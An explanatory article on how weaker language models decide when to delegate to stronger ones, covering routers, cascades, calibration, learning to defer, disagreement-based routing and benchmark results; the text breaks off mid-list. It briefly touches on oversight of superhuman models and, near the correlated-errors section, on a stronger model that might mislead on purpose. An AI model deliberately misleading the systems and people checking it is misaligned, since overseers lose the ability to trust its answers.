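# Can weaker AI models decide when to delegate to stronger ones, and is knowing one's limits separable from skill?

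## What does it mean for a weaker model to decide when to delegate?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in different sizes. Small models are faster and cheaper, but large ones make fewer mistakes. The price difference can be great. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) noted that a million output tokens (word fragments) cost $1.25 from Claude 3 Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's range at the time, and $75 from Claude 3 Opus, the large one. Delegation is a compromise in which the weaker model, meaning the one that succeeds less often on the tasks in question, does what it can and hands the rest to the stronger one. This works if the right tasks are handed over, and the weaker model often has to choose them.

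Proofreading an email on a phone is an everyday example. A small model on the phone may manage the task alone, which is fast and keeps the text on the device, or the phone can send the email to a much larger model in a data centre. Apple says that in its own system, a model on the device analyses whether the device can complete the task, and if the task needs a larger model, the device sends the relevant data to Apple's servers. Apple's line-up has since grown to two models on the device and three on servers, with the most capable one reserved for the hardest requests, according to smartmania.cz's *Apple odkryl karty* (2026), a Czech press report from June.

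If the phone sends away an email it could have handled, it wastes money and time. If it keeps one it can't handle, the user gets a bad proofread and may never learn that a better one was available.

### When the decision falls, and who makes it

The phone decides whether to delegate before any model has produced an answer. Deciding this early wastes no work, but it also leaves the phone with the least information to go on. To study this kind of decision, researchers ask a model for its in-advance confidence, the probability of success that it states before trying. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had it write the code to see whether it did.

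A system can also let the weaker model answer first and pass the query to a stronger model only if the answer looks unreliable. Engineers call this a cascade. Seeing the answer gives the system more evidence for the decision, since bad answers often have visible flaws, but every query it passes up needs two attempts.

A model can also decide to delegate during the work, which hardly comes up for a quick question but matters a lot for a long job. A model that is fixing a bug across many files may look capable at the outset and be stuck an hour later. Anthropic sells a tool for this situation, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026). A smaller model runs the whole task and consults a larger one when it meets a decision it can't reasonably solve. The larger model returns a plan or a correction and the smaller one carries on, so this is closer to asking for advice than to handing over the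 job. According to Anthropic's documentation, no fixed rule sets the timing, but the smaller model tends to consult before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before it declares a task done.

Anthropic reported that its small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 41.2% with a larger Opus model as advisor. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't measure how well Haiku chose when to ask for help. The score may have risen because Haiku asked at the right moments, or because good advice helps at almost any moment.

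The weaker model can decide for itself whether to delegate. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a query and, before attempting it, outputs a decision to solve it or delegate it. The alternative is a router, a separate component that picks a model for each query. Ong and colleagues built a router that learned mainly from people's votes on which of two chatbot answers they preferred. It estimates the probability that the stronger model's answer would beat the weaker model's, and sends the query to the stronger model when that probability reaches a chosen threshold.

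The two arrangements can look identical from outside, but they draw on different knowledge. A router needs information about queries and how two other systems tend to handle them. A weaker model that decides for itself needs, or at least could use, self-knowledge, meaning the ability to predict whether it will succeed at a task.

### From teaching the stronger model to calling it

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, had earlier paired weak models with strong ones for a different purpose, to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers make chatbots helpful largely by having people rate their answers and training the model towards the highly rated ones. That works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but they mostly won't be able to if future models write a million lines of intricate code.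 The supervisor will then be weaker than the model it supervises. Nobody could test that situation directly in 2023, so the team ran an analogous experiment with a weak model in place of the human.

They took a small model and trained it on correctly labelled examples of some task. This was the weak supervisor. They had it label fresh examples, mistakes and all, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

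$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

where each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the large model gets 80% with correct labels, and it gets 70% with the supervisor's labels. Then PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that merely matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if the teacher had made no mistakes scores 1.

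The students beat their teachers almost everywhere, even though rewarding them for copying those teachers might be expected to give a PGR near zero. In the conference version (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) typically recovered around half the gap on 22 language benchmarks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It was roughly 10% on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task nearest to the original worry. An extra training term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions raised median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

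Burns and colleagues proposed that the large model already has most of the ability from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to draw it out. They also acknowledged that this might make the method look better than it is. These models had learned from human-level text, so they already had the human-level abilities being tested. Superhuman ability might be harder to draw out.

Later results are also mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the test data differ in kind from the training data, the simple version of the method often leaves the student worse than its supervisor, with a PGR below zero. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI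 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-sized production model, it improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

In delegation, the weaker model decides when to call the stronger one instead of teaching it. Its wrong answers therefore matter less, provided it can tell which tasks it will get wrong, but its errors of judgement about when to delegate matter more. The student in the 2023 experiment could override a bad label because it saw the example itself, whereas a stronger model can't correct a mistake on a task that is never passed to it.

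PGR carries over to the new arrangement almost unchanged. Ong and colleagues defined it for a routed system as

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{r(\text{system}) - r(\text{weaker})}{r(\text{stronger}) - r(\text{weaker})}$$

where $r$ is the average quality of the answers. There is one catch, which they point out: a system that sends everything to the stronger model gets a perfect 1 and saves nothing. PGR for a delegating system therefore means little without the share of queries that went up. A useful yardstick is a system that picks at random. If it sends up a share $c$ of the queries, it recovers on average a share $c$ of the gap, so half the calls buy half the gap. In the example that Ong and colleagues use to illustrate their measures, with GPT-4 as the stronger model, a router recovers half the gap with about 37% of the calls. The distance between 37% and 50% is what its judgement was worth at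 that point. They also average PGR over the whole range from no calls to all calls, and on that measure picking at random comes out at 0.5.

### Calibration and discrimination

Deciding when to delegate depends most on a kind of judgement other than calibration, although calibration is valuable and people often say that a model should have it.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. It is overconfident when its average stated probability exceeds its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates the tasks it will solve from the tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen task it solved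 than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Now take ten tasks and two models, A and B, each of which solves five of them.

Model A assigns every task a 50% chance of success and solves half of them, so its calibration is perfect and its overconfidence is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every solved task ties with every failed one. Model B assigns 95% to each of the five tasks it will solve and 85% to each of the five it will fail. Its average confidence is 90% and its success rate is 50%, so it is badly calibrated, with overconfidence of 40 percentage points. But its AUROC is 1, because the solved task gets the higher confidence in all 25 pairs of a solved and a failed task.

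Suppose a stronger model can do all ten tasks, and the budget allows five calls to it. Model A has no basis for choosing, so it might as well delegate at random. On average, it delegates 2.5 of the five tasks it would fail, so the pair solves 7.5 tasks and PGR is 0.5. If Model B delegates whenever its confidence falls below 90%, it delegates exactly the five tasks it would fail, so the pair solves all ten and PGR is 1.

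That result depends on setting the cut-off at 90%. At 50%, which seems sensible, Model B delegates nothing and PGR is 0. Discrimination comes first because it limits what any threshold can achieve, and the threshold then determines how much of that the system gets. Model B's fault is also easier to repair than Model A's, which no cut-off can fix. Anyone with a modest set of graded tasks can discover that Model B's "85%" means failure and move the cut-off accordingly.

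(Strictly, the tasks should be ranked by the gain from delegating, the stronger model's chance of success minus the weaker model's, because sending up a task that neither can do buys nothing.)

Calibration is still useful. A cut-off tuned on programming tasks may be badly off for legal questions if the model overstates its chances of success by a different amount there. And a model that has to weigh the price of a call against the risk of failure without a tuned cut-off needs probability estimates that match how often it actually succeeds.

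Real systems fall between the two extremes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-3.5's confidence in its multiple-choice answers had an AUROC of 0.751. People who read the model's explanations and judged the same answers had an AUROC of 0.589, not far above guessing. The best confidence score in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepts are correct. A different cut-off would change both percentages but not the AUROC.

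Experimental evidence suggests that the threshold matters separately from discrimination. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming tasks, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Models gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Over nine offers, with the earlier results in view, several models (the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 most of all) earned much more. Their AUROC barely improved. The main change was that they accepted fewer tasks, which amounts to raising the threshold. This raised their earnings only because their discrimination was already above chance. At an AUROC of 0.5, they would still have failed about half of the tasks they accepted.

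Yang and colleagues found the opposite failure, a sensible rate of delegation applied to the wrong tasks, when they trained a small model on mathematics problems. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and could in fact solve 81.8%. But its decisions about whether to delegate were right only 79.0% of the time, so the close match between those rates overstates how well it knew its limits. Never delegating would have been right 81.8% of the time.

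To delegate well, a weaker model has to rank its own tasks and draw the line in the right place. Whether it can do so is mostly a matter of measurement. A separate question is whether knowing a limit requires the skill that lies beyond it. There is a respectable argument that it does, because seeing that a proof is wrong generally takes the mathematics needed to get it right. If that holds in general, weaker models will be worst at delegating exactly where they most need to. But someone who speaks no Hungarian still knows that they can't translate a Hungarian poem. The harder case is someone with two years of evening classes, who can miss an idiom in the poem and feel no doubt about their reading.

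## What does a good decision to delegate depend on?

Someone who knows they can't translate a Hungarian poem still doesn't know whether to pay a translator. If the poem relies on a pun, the translator may fail too, and the fee would be wasted. The decision depends on both people's chances of success and on the price.

### The rule

Take a single task. Let $w$ be the weaker model's chance of getting it right and $s$ the stronger model's. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the stronger model, in the same units as success, so that $c = 0.1$ means a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Keeping the task is then worth $w$ and delegating it is worth $s - c$, so the system should delegate when

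$$s - w > c$$

The left-hand side is the gain from delegating.

Many operators have a budget instead of a price, such as a limit of one third on the share of tasks the stronger model can take. The system should then rank the tasks by gain and delegate from the top until the budget runs out or the gain reaches zero. If it instead delegated a task with a gain of 0.1 and kept one with a gain of 0.3, swapping the two would add 0.2 correct answers on average without using extra calls. Every selection other than the top of the ranking allows a swap like this, so none can beat it. The gain of the last task that fits the budget then works as the threshold, as $c$ did.

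Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved this for a pair of models in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They also showed that the loss from a wrong decision equals the difference between the task's gain and the threshold. For example, keeping a task with a gain of 0.11 when the threshold is 0.10 loses 0.01 correct answers on average. Rough estimates therefore do little harm as long as they put the very large and very small gains on the correct side of the threshold.

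Now suppose that tasks come in three types, equally common, and that the budget covers a third of them.

| Task type | Weaker model's chance | Stronger model's chance | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

On its own, the weaker model solves 53.3% of the tasks. The obvious policy is to hand over the type it is least confident about, which is B, and that lifts accuracy to 55.0%. Handing over C lifts it to 66.7%. Picking a third of the tasks at random would give 58.9%, so the obvious policy is worse than no judgement at all. (Sending everything up would give 70%. In terms of performance gap recovered, B scores 0.1, random choice 0.33 and C 0.8.)

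The weaker model in this example has perfect self-knowledge, since its confidence on each type of question equals its true chance of success. But it has no information about the stronger model's chance of success. Type B might be questions about events so obscure that neither model's training data covers them, and type C might be long calculations that only the stronger model can do reliably. To delegate well, a model has to estimate where the stronger model would do better, as well as know its own limits.

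### How a rule for refusing became a rule for delegating

In the oldest form of the rule, a single model either answers or refuses, and there is no second model to delegate to. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, considered machines that read printed characters and may refuse one they would probably misread. He looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given refusal rate, which is the budget version of the problem. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for refusing and a general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate.

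*Chow's rule* sets a fixed penalty for refusing. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the machine refuses when the expected penalty for answering is higher than that. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a refusal, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least $1 - c$. This is the delegation rule with $s = 1$. It assumes that whoever handles the refused characters is always right, or at least equally good at all of them, since a lower constant $s$ only moves the cut-off.

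The rule also needs accurate probability estimates to be optimal, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class of object.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped the assumption that the second decision-maker is equally good at everything, and called the resulting problem learning to defer. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the older problem when the second decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case. They give the example of a model that screens for melanoma but is poor at spotting the unpigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when it is uncertain.

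One experiment tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. The model could defer to a second classifier, which had one extra fact about each defendant. The experiment made this classifier inconsistent by flipping its predictions for younger defendants with a probability of 30%, which left it less accurate overall than the model deferring to it. A model trained with a fixed penalty for refusing gained hardly more from its first 10% of referrals than from its last 10%. A model trained to take the second classifier into account kept raising the system's accuracy through roughly its first 40% of referrals, and it referred more of the older defendants, on whom the second classifier was reliable. The best combinations were more accurate than either classifier alone. So delegation can improve accuracy even when the helper is worse on average,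 provided that the helper is better on some tasks and the decider knows which.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated that when the expert costs nothing, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. They also pointed out a weakness in the natural approach of training a model first, then comparing its estimated confidence with the expert's. Suppose there are two groups of cases, the expert handles the larger group perfectly, and the model is too simple to learn both. A model trained on its own will try to fit both groups and may end up good at neither, whereas a model trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one. People who pair two finished chatbots usually can't retrain them this way, so they have to estimate the gain from delegating for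 the models as they are.

### When the weaker model's confidence is enough

Many cascades ignore the stronger model's chance of success, $s$, and delegate the tasks the weaker model is least confident about. Jitkrittum and colleagues asked why this so often works. They found that confidence alone gives the best possible results at every budget if ranking the tasks by the weaker model's chance of success, $w$, puts them in the same order as ranking them by $w - s$. The tasks the weaker model is worst at are then also the ones where delegating helps most.

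In the simplest case, the stronger model is equally good at everything. If the stronger model in the example instead had a 0.90 chance of success on all three types, the gains would be 0 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.40 for C. Delegating the type the weaker model is least confident about would then be the right policy, raising accuracy to 76.7%. A very capable stronger model comes close to this case because its chance of success is near 1 on most tasks.

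Jitkrittum and colleagues then built cases where the condition fails. They used two image classifiers and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which 119 of the classes are dogs. The weaker classifier trained on all the pictures, and the stronger one trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, using both classifiers' confidence worked little better than using the weaker one's alone. When they cut the share to 4% and then 2%, the stronger classifier became a dog specialist. A cascade that used only the weaker classifier's confidence kept sending the specialist pictures of other things, which lowered the cascade's accuracy.

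Using the stronger classifier's confidence to decide when to delegate defeats the purpose, since it requires running that classifier on every picture. They therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from delegating using only the weaker classifier's output. Its training data was a set of labelled pictures on which they had already run both classifiers. The network recovered much of the lost accuracy, especially when the budget allowed few calls. In another test, they scrambled the training labels of some classes so that neither classifier could do better than chance on them. The network learned not to delegate pictures on which the weaker classifier's confidence was extremely low. This matches the right policy in the three-type example, which is to keep B and delegate C.

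The prediction can fail too. When the specialist's training included 8% of the other pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and the small network fitted its training examples closely but did poorly on new ones. If the stronger model's failures follow no pattern visible in the weaker model's output, there is nothing to learn, and the system falls back on confidence. These experiments all used image classifiers, and the team left language for later work.

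### Estimating the gain without an answer key

Training a network to predict the gain requires examples that somebody has marked. Marking is easy for pictures of dogs but harder for much of what language models do, such as choosing the next click on a website. In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania looked for a way to estimate the gain without any marking.

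They began with a theorem that extends the rule to a weaker model that may try a question several times. Suppose it gives answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that an answer $y$ is correct, and let $t$ be the probability that the stronger model's answer would be correct. The best policy takes the weaker model's most probable answer and replaces it with the stronger model's when

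$$\Delta = t - \max_i q(y_i) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is zero or more and keeps the number of calls within budget. The proof first fixes the decision about delegating and observes that returning a more probable answer can only help, so the candidate must be the best of the $n$. After that, the only choice left is where to spend the calls, and the swapping argument settles it. A fuller version of the theorem also says how many tries to plan. Each extra try improves on the best answer so far by less, on average, than the one before, so the system should stop adding tries when the expected improvement falls below their price. With a single answer the theorem reduces to the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues.

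Both $q$ and $t$ depend on the correct answer. Noorani and colleagues replaced them with a score that depends only on how often answers match, which they call *corrected disagreement*:

$$S = \min_i \Pr(Y_s \neq y_i) - \Pr(Y_s \neq Y_s')$$

Here $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ are two independent answers from the stronger model to the same question. The first term is the chance that the stronger model disagrees with the weaker one. If there are several answers, this term uses the one the stronger model is least likely to contradict. The second term is the chance that the stronger model disagrees with itself.

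Suppose the weaker model answers "12" to two different problems. On the first, the stronger model answers "15" nine times in ten and "12" otherwise. It disagrees with the weaker model 90% of the time and with itself 18% of the time, and subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of 0.72. On the second problem, the stronger model gives ten different answers equally often, none of them "12". It disagrees with the weaker model every time and with itself 90% of the time, so the score is 0.10. Ranking by disagreement with the weaker model alone would delegate the second problem first. Subtracting self-disagreement gives priority to the first problem, where the stronger model's more consistent answers suggest it can help.

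The derivation contains one approximation. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the stronger model gives the answer $y$. It is right when its answer matches the truth, so $t = \sum_y q(y)\,p(y)$, and for a single weak answer $y_1$ the true gain is

$$\Delta = \sum_y q(y)\,p(y) - q(y_1)$$

Noorani and colleagues put $p$ in place of the unknown $q$, which gives

$$S = \sum_y p(y)^2 - p(y_1)$$

The sum is now the chance that two of the stronger model's answers agree, and $p(y_1)$ is the chance that one of its answers agrees with the weaker model's, so this is corrected disagreement in another form. The approximation effectively scores each answer by how likely the stronger model is to give it. For a question with one right answer, it is guaranteed to be exact only if the stronger model always gives that answer.

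To see how much worse the approximation is than the ideal, they sampled both models many times on three benchmarks and compared the score with two ideals that need an answer key. These were the true gain and perfect knowledge of whether the weaker model's answer was correct, which is the most that any measure of that model's confidence could provide. With a budget of up to 40% of the queries, both corrected and uncorrected disagreement beat perfect knowledge of the weaker model's correctness. As in the three-type example, someone who knows only which answers are wrong can't tell which of them the stronger model would put right, and a small budget doesn't cover them all. At very large budgets, perfect knowledge did slightly better because it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

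In a working system nobody can sample the stronger model before deciding whether to call it. Noorani and colleagues ran both models on training questions beforehand, counted the disagreements, and trained two small predictors on the weaker model's internal activations. One predicts whether the stronger model would disagree with this answer, and the other whether it would disagree with itself on this question. Only the weaker model has to run when a new query arrives. For comparison they trained a similar predictor on marked answers to judge whether the weaker model was correct. These are their accuracy figures when the weaker model answers once and the system delegates 20% of the queries:

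| Test | Weaker model alone | Predicted correctness (needs marked answers) | Disagreement | Corrected disagreement | True gain known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Spider (database queries) | 49.9% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| AceCode (programming) | 44.7% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

The correction adds five points in mathematics and almost nothing on database queries and programming. Corrected disagreement captures about two thirds of the possible improvement on MATH-500 but little more than a third on AceCode, so the theory of the decision is sounder than the estimates it relies on. Extra tries by the weaker model also helped a simpler method, which delegates when the model's own answers differ. With eight tries and half the queries delegated, that method did slightly better in mathematics, 69.4% to 68.6%. It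 did worse on database queries and programming, where it is hard to tell whether two different-looking answers are equivalent.

The team also tested tasks with many steps, where the system decides at each step which model's action to carry out. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model Qwen3-8B could delegate to a model trained specially for the task. With about 40% of actions delegated, the system completed 46.0% of the shopping tasks using corrected disagreement, 26.0% using uncorrected disagreement, 20.0% using random delegation, and 14.5% using the simpler method of checking whether the small model's proposed actions agreed. The simpler method did worse than random delegation at every delegation rate tested. With 20% of actions delegated, uncorrected disagreement also did worse than random delegation, at 6.5% against 16.0%. A likely explanation is that shopping allows many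 reasonable next clicks, so two models often differ when nothing is wrong.

With only 200 tasks, the lead of corrected disagreement over random choice at the 20% budget (21.0% against 16.0%) could easily be luck. On a measure that gives partial credit, uncorrected disagreement beat the corrected version at the 60% budget. In the other environment, a test of calling software tools in the right sequence, the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, also performed poorly. Both disagreement scores beat the best alternative that needs no marking, but the correction made no statistically significant difference. That fits the theory, since the approximation relies on the stronger model being mostly right.

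### When the stronger model is wrong

Suppose the stronger model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time. If the weaker model gives a different answer, the score is 1, the highest possible, whether that answer is right or wrong. Delegating then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one if the weaker model was right, and wastes a call if it was wrong.

If both models make the same mistake, the score is 0 and the system keeps the weaker model's answer. That is the right delegation decision, because calling the stronger model would only have produced the same mistake. But this case looks the same as one where both models are right, so nothing prompts anyone to check the answer.

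When the two models share some errors, the system can fail to delegate when it should. Suppose the weaker model always gives the same wrong answer, while the stronger model gives that answer half the time and the right answer the other half. Delegating would raise the chance of success from zero to 50%. But the stronger model disagrees with itself as often as it disagrees with the weaker one, so the score is 0 and the system does not delegate.

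Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, which matters because a company's small model often calls its large one. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and also found that mistakes grow more similar as capability increases. The more capable the stronger model is, the more often its answers can stand in for the correct ones,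 but its remaining errors may be harder to catch by comparing it with another capable model.

Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when one model judges others using its own answers as the answer key, which is essentially what corrected disagreement does. Each judge overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The weaker model in a delegating pair would be overrated for the same reason.

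Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, and the second model doesn't always have to be stronger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to detect a first model's errors. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, how well this worked had no clear relation to the gap in ability between the two. A model of similar size but different design was enough, though a stronger one helped with open-ended factual questions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a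 project that used models to translate software. The first silently wrong translation was discovered because a second model, brought in to save money, produced a different result.

A delegating system that relies on disagreement therefore needs some answers marked right or wrong, at least for a small random sample of the cases where the models agree. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to measure the error for each pair of model and judge. Without such a check, the operator can't tell how often the models agree on a wrong answer, and the problem is worse if the stronger model might mislead on purpose.

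## How do routers and cascades decide, and how well do they do?

Working systems rarely estimate directly how much delegating would help. A router infers the gain from the text of the query, and a cascade infers it from the weaker model's answer. A good way to test these inferences is to compare the system with random delegation at the same cost. Many published tests omit this comparison, although it takes only simple arithmetic, because delegating half the queries at random gives, on average, a cost and an accuracy halfway between those of the two models.

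### Reading only the query

Researchers still use two routers from 2024, Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, as baselines for newer ones. Hybrid LLM trains a small text classifier to predict, from the query alone, how often the weaker model's answer will be about as good as the stronger model's. For training, both models answer a set of queries, and an automatic measure called BARTScore rates the answers. Hybrid LLM estimates this frequency for each query by comparing the ratings, with a margin in the weaker model's favor. The trained system sends queries that score above a cut-off to the weaker model. RouteLLM, described earlier, learned from people's votes instead. Its usual version reads the query as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

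Both designs learn which answer looks better, which may not be the correct one. In *Firewall Routing*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead trained a router on correctness. They had a small and a large Llama model (1 billion and 70 billion parameters) answer each training question 32 times, then marked the answers to estimate the weaker model's chance of success, $w$, and the stronger model's, $s$, on that question. One version of their router learns to predict $(1-w)s$, the probability that the weaker model fails and the stronger one succeeds. In the three-type example above, this is 0.45 for type C and 0.20 for type B, so questions that both models get wrong mostly stay with the weaker one.

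These are the percentages of correct answers when each router delegates half the queries:

| Method | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delegation | 35.0 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Hybrid LLM | 34.4 | 20.8 | 10.5 |
| RouteLLM | 36.3 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Firewall Routing | 39.0 | 22.2 | 10.7 |

Hybrid LLM clearly beats random delegation only in mathematics, and RouteLLM hardly beats it in any subject. RouteLLM ran with its published weights, which were trained on votes about other chatbots, so it had no information about these two models. The new router gains four or five points on the two subjects it was trained on and almost nothing on programming, which was not in its training data. Scores are low throughout because the models got each question with no instructions. Even the large model solved only about a quarter of the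 mathematics problems.

### Scoring the weaker model's answer

FrugalGPT (2023) is a cascade with a separate scorer. The scorer reads the query and the weaker model's answer and estimates how reliable the answer is. If the score falls below a cut-off, the query goes to the next model. The scorer needs enough skill to spot a bad answer. When Zheng, Xu and colleagues rebuilt FrugalGPT for comparison in *DiSRouter* (2025), the original scorer, a small language model, did so poorly that they replaced it with a better one.

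*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent evaluation of these older designs. It paired Qwen3-235B, a cheap model, with GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, on ten tests. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy and cost figures.

| System | Cost (GPT-5 alone = 100) | Accuracy | Random delegation at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 6 | 55.7% | |
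| Hybrid LLM | 15 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| FrugalGPT | 47 | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| RouteLLM | 89 | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 alone | 100 | 66.0% | |

FrugalGPT did slightly worse than random delegation, and its true result is probably worse still. On ArenaHard, a test of following instructions, it scored 84.8% where Qwen alone scored 74.2%, but it spent only enough to send at most about 2% of the queries to GPT-5. That is too few to raise the score by ten points, so something in the scoring looks wrong. RouteLLM's ArenaHard score is also suspiciously high. Without ArenaHard, FrugalGPT falls about two points below random delegation and RouteLLM stays about two points above it.

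FrugalGPT spent 63% of its money on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions where the weaker model's answers looked worst. GPT-5 raises accuracy on these questions from 9% to 27%. It would have helped more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by raising accuracy from 59% to 84%, but FrugalGPT delegated very few of those and scored 60%.

RouteLLM could beat GPT-5 overall by recognising one kind of question. Its costs and scores match GPT-5's on most of the tests. The main exception is SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where its cost implies that it left most questions with Qwen, which scores higher than GPT-5 on that test (54% to 48%).

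Cascades have since become more careful about the cut-off. In the version that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only a Helper, but Also a Teacher*, take as standard, confidence usually comes from the probabilities that the weaker model assigns to the words of its answer. A calibration procedure tries cut-offs on marked questions until it finds one that satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

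where $\lambda$ is the cut-off and $\alpha$ the error rate the operator will accept. The procedure may itself be unlucky in its sample of questions, so the guarantee holds only with a high probability that the operator also sets. It limits errors among the answers the weaker model keeps, but it doesn't guarantee that the delegated queries were worth delegating.

Wu and colleagues' own system tries to avoid repeat calls to the stronger model. When the stronger model solves a delegated query, it also writes a general strategy for problems of that kind, which the system stores and shows to the weaker model when a similar query arrives. This cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48% and raised the system's accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points. Some of the tests suited this approach well. One, for example, contains eight variants of every problem.

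### Asking the weaker model to check its answer

In AutoMix, the weaker model answers and then judges several times whether its answer is right, instead of relying on a separate scorer. A decision procedure designed for situations with hidden facts (here, whether the answer is correct) combines these judgments to decide whether to call a larger model.

Zheng and colleagues ran AutoMix on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using ten rounds of self-checking. They set the cost per query at 0.1 for the smallest model and 0.9 for the largest, and counted self-checking as costing as much as the answer. At a setting meant to balance accuracy and cost, AutoMix got 58% right at an average cost of 0.58. Using the 3-billion-parameter model for every query would have got 73% right at a cost of 0.40.

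The cost of self-checking explains only part of this. If AutoMix passed queries straight from the smallest model to the largest, its cost implies that it delegated 42% of them. Delegating 42% at random would score 58%, the same as AutoMix. In the setting that prioritizes accuracy, its cost of 1.10 is exactly the cost of having the smallest model answer and check every query, then sending them all to the largest. On these figures, self-checking gave no useful information with a model of half a billion parameters, though a larger model might do better.

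Self-REF, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, trains the weaker model to signal its confidence. It fine-tunes the model on its own answers, with one special token after the correct ones and another after the incorrect ones. When the model later answers a new query, the relative probability of the two tokens serves as its confidence. This takes much less computation than repeated checking, but it requires answers marked correct or incorrect and the ability to retrain the model. Like AutoMix, it needs the weaker model to finish its answer before the system can decide whether to delegate.

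### Asking the same question several times

A model can be sure of every word it writes and still give a different answer next time. *Semantic entropy* measures how much its answers vary in meaning. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used it to decide when a small model should delegate:

1. Put the query to the small model five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
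2. Extract the answer from each reply and group the answers that mean the same. In a multiple-choice test, a group is simply all the replies with the same letter.
3. Let $q_1, \dots, q_C$ be the shares of the replies in each of the $C$ groups, and compute $H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$.
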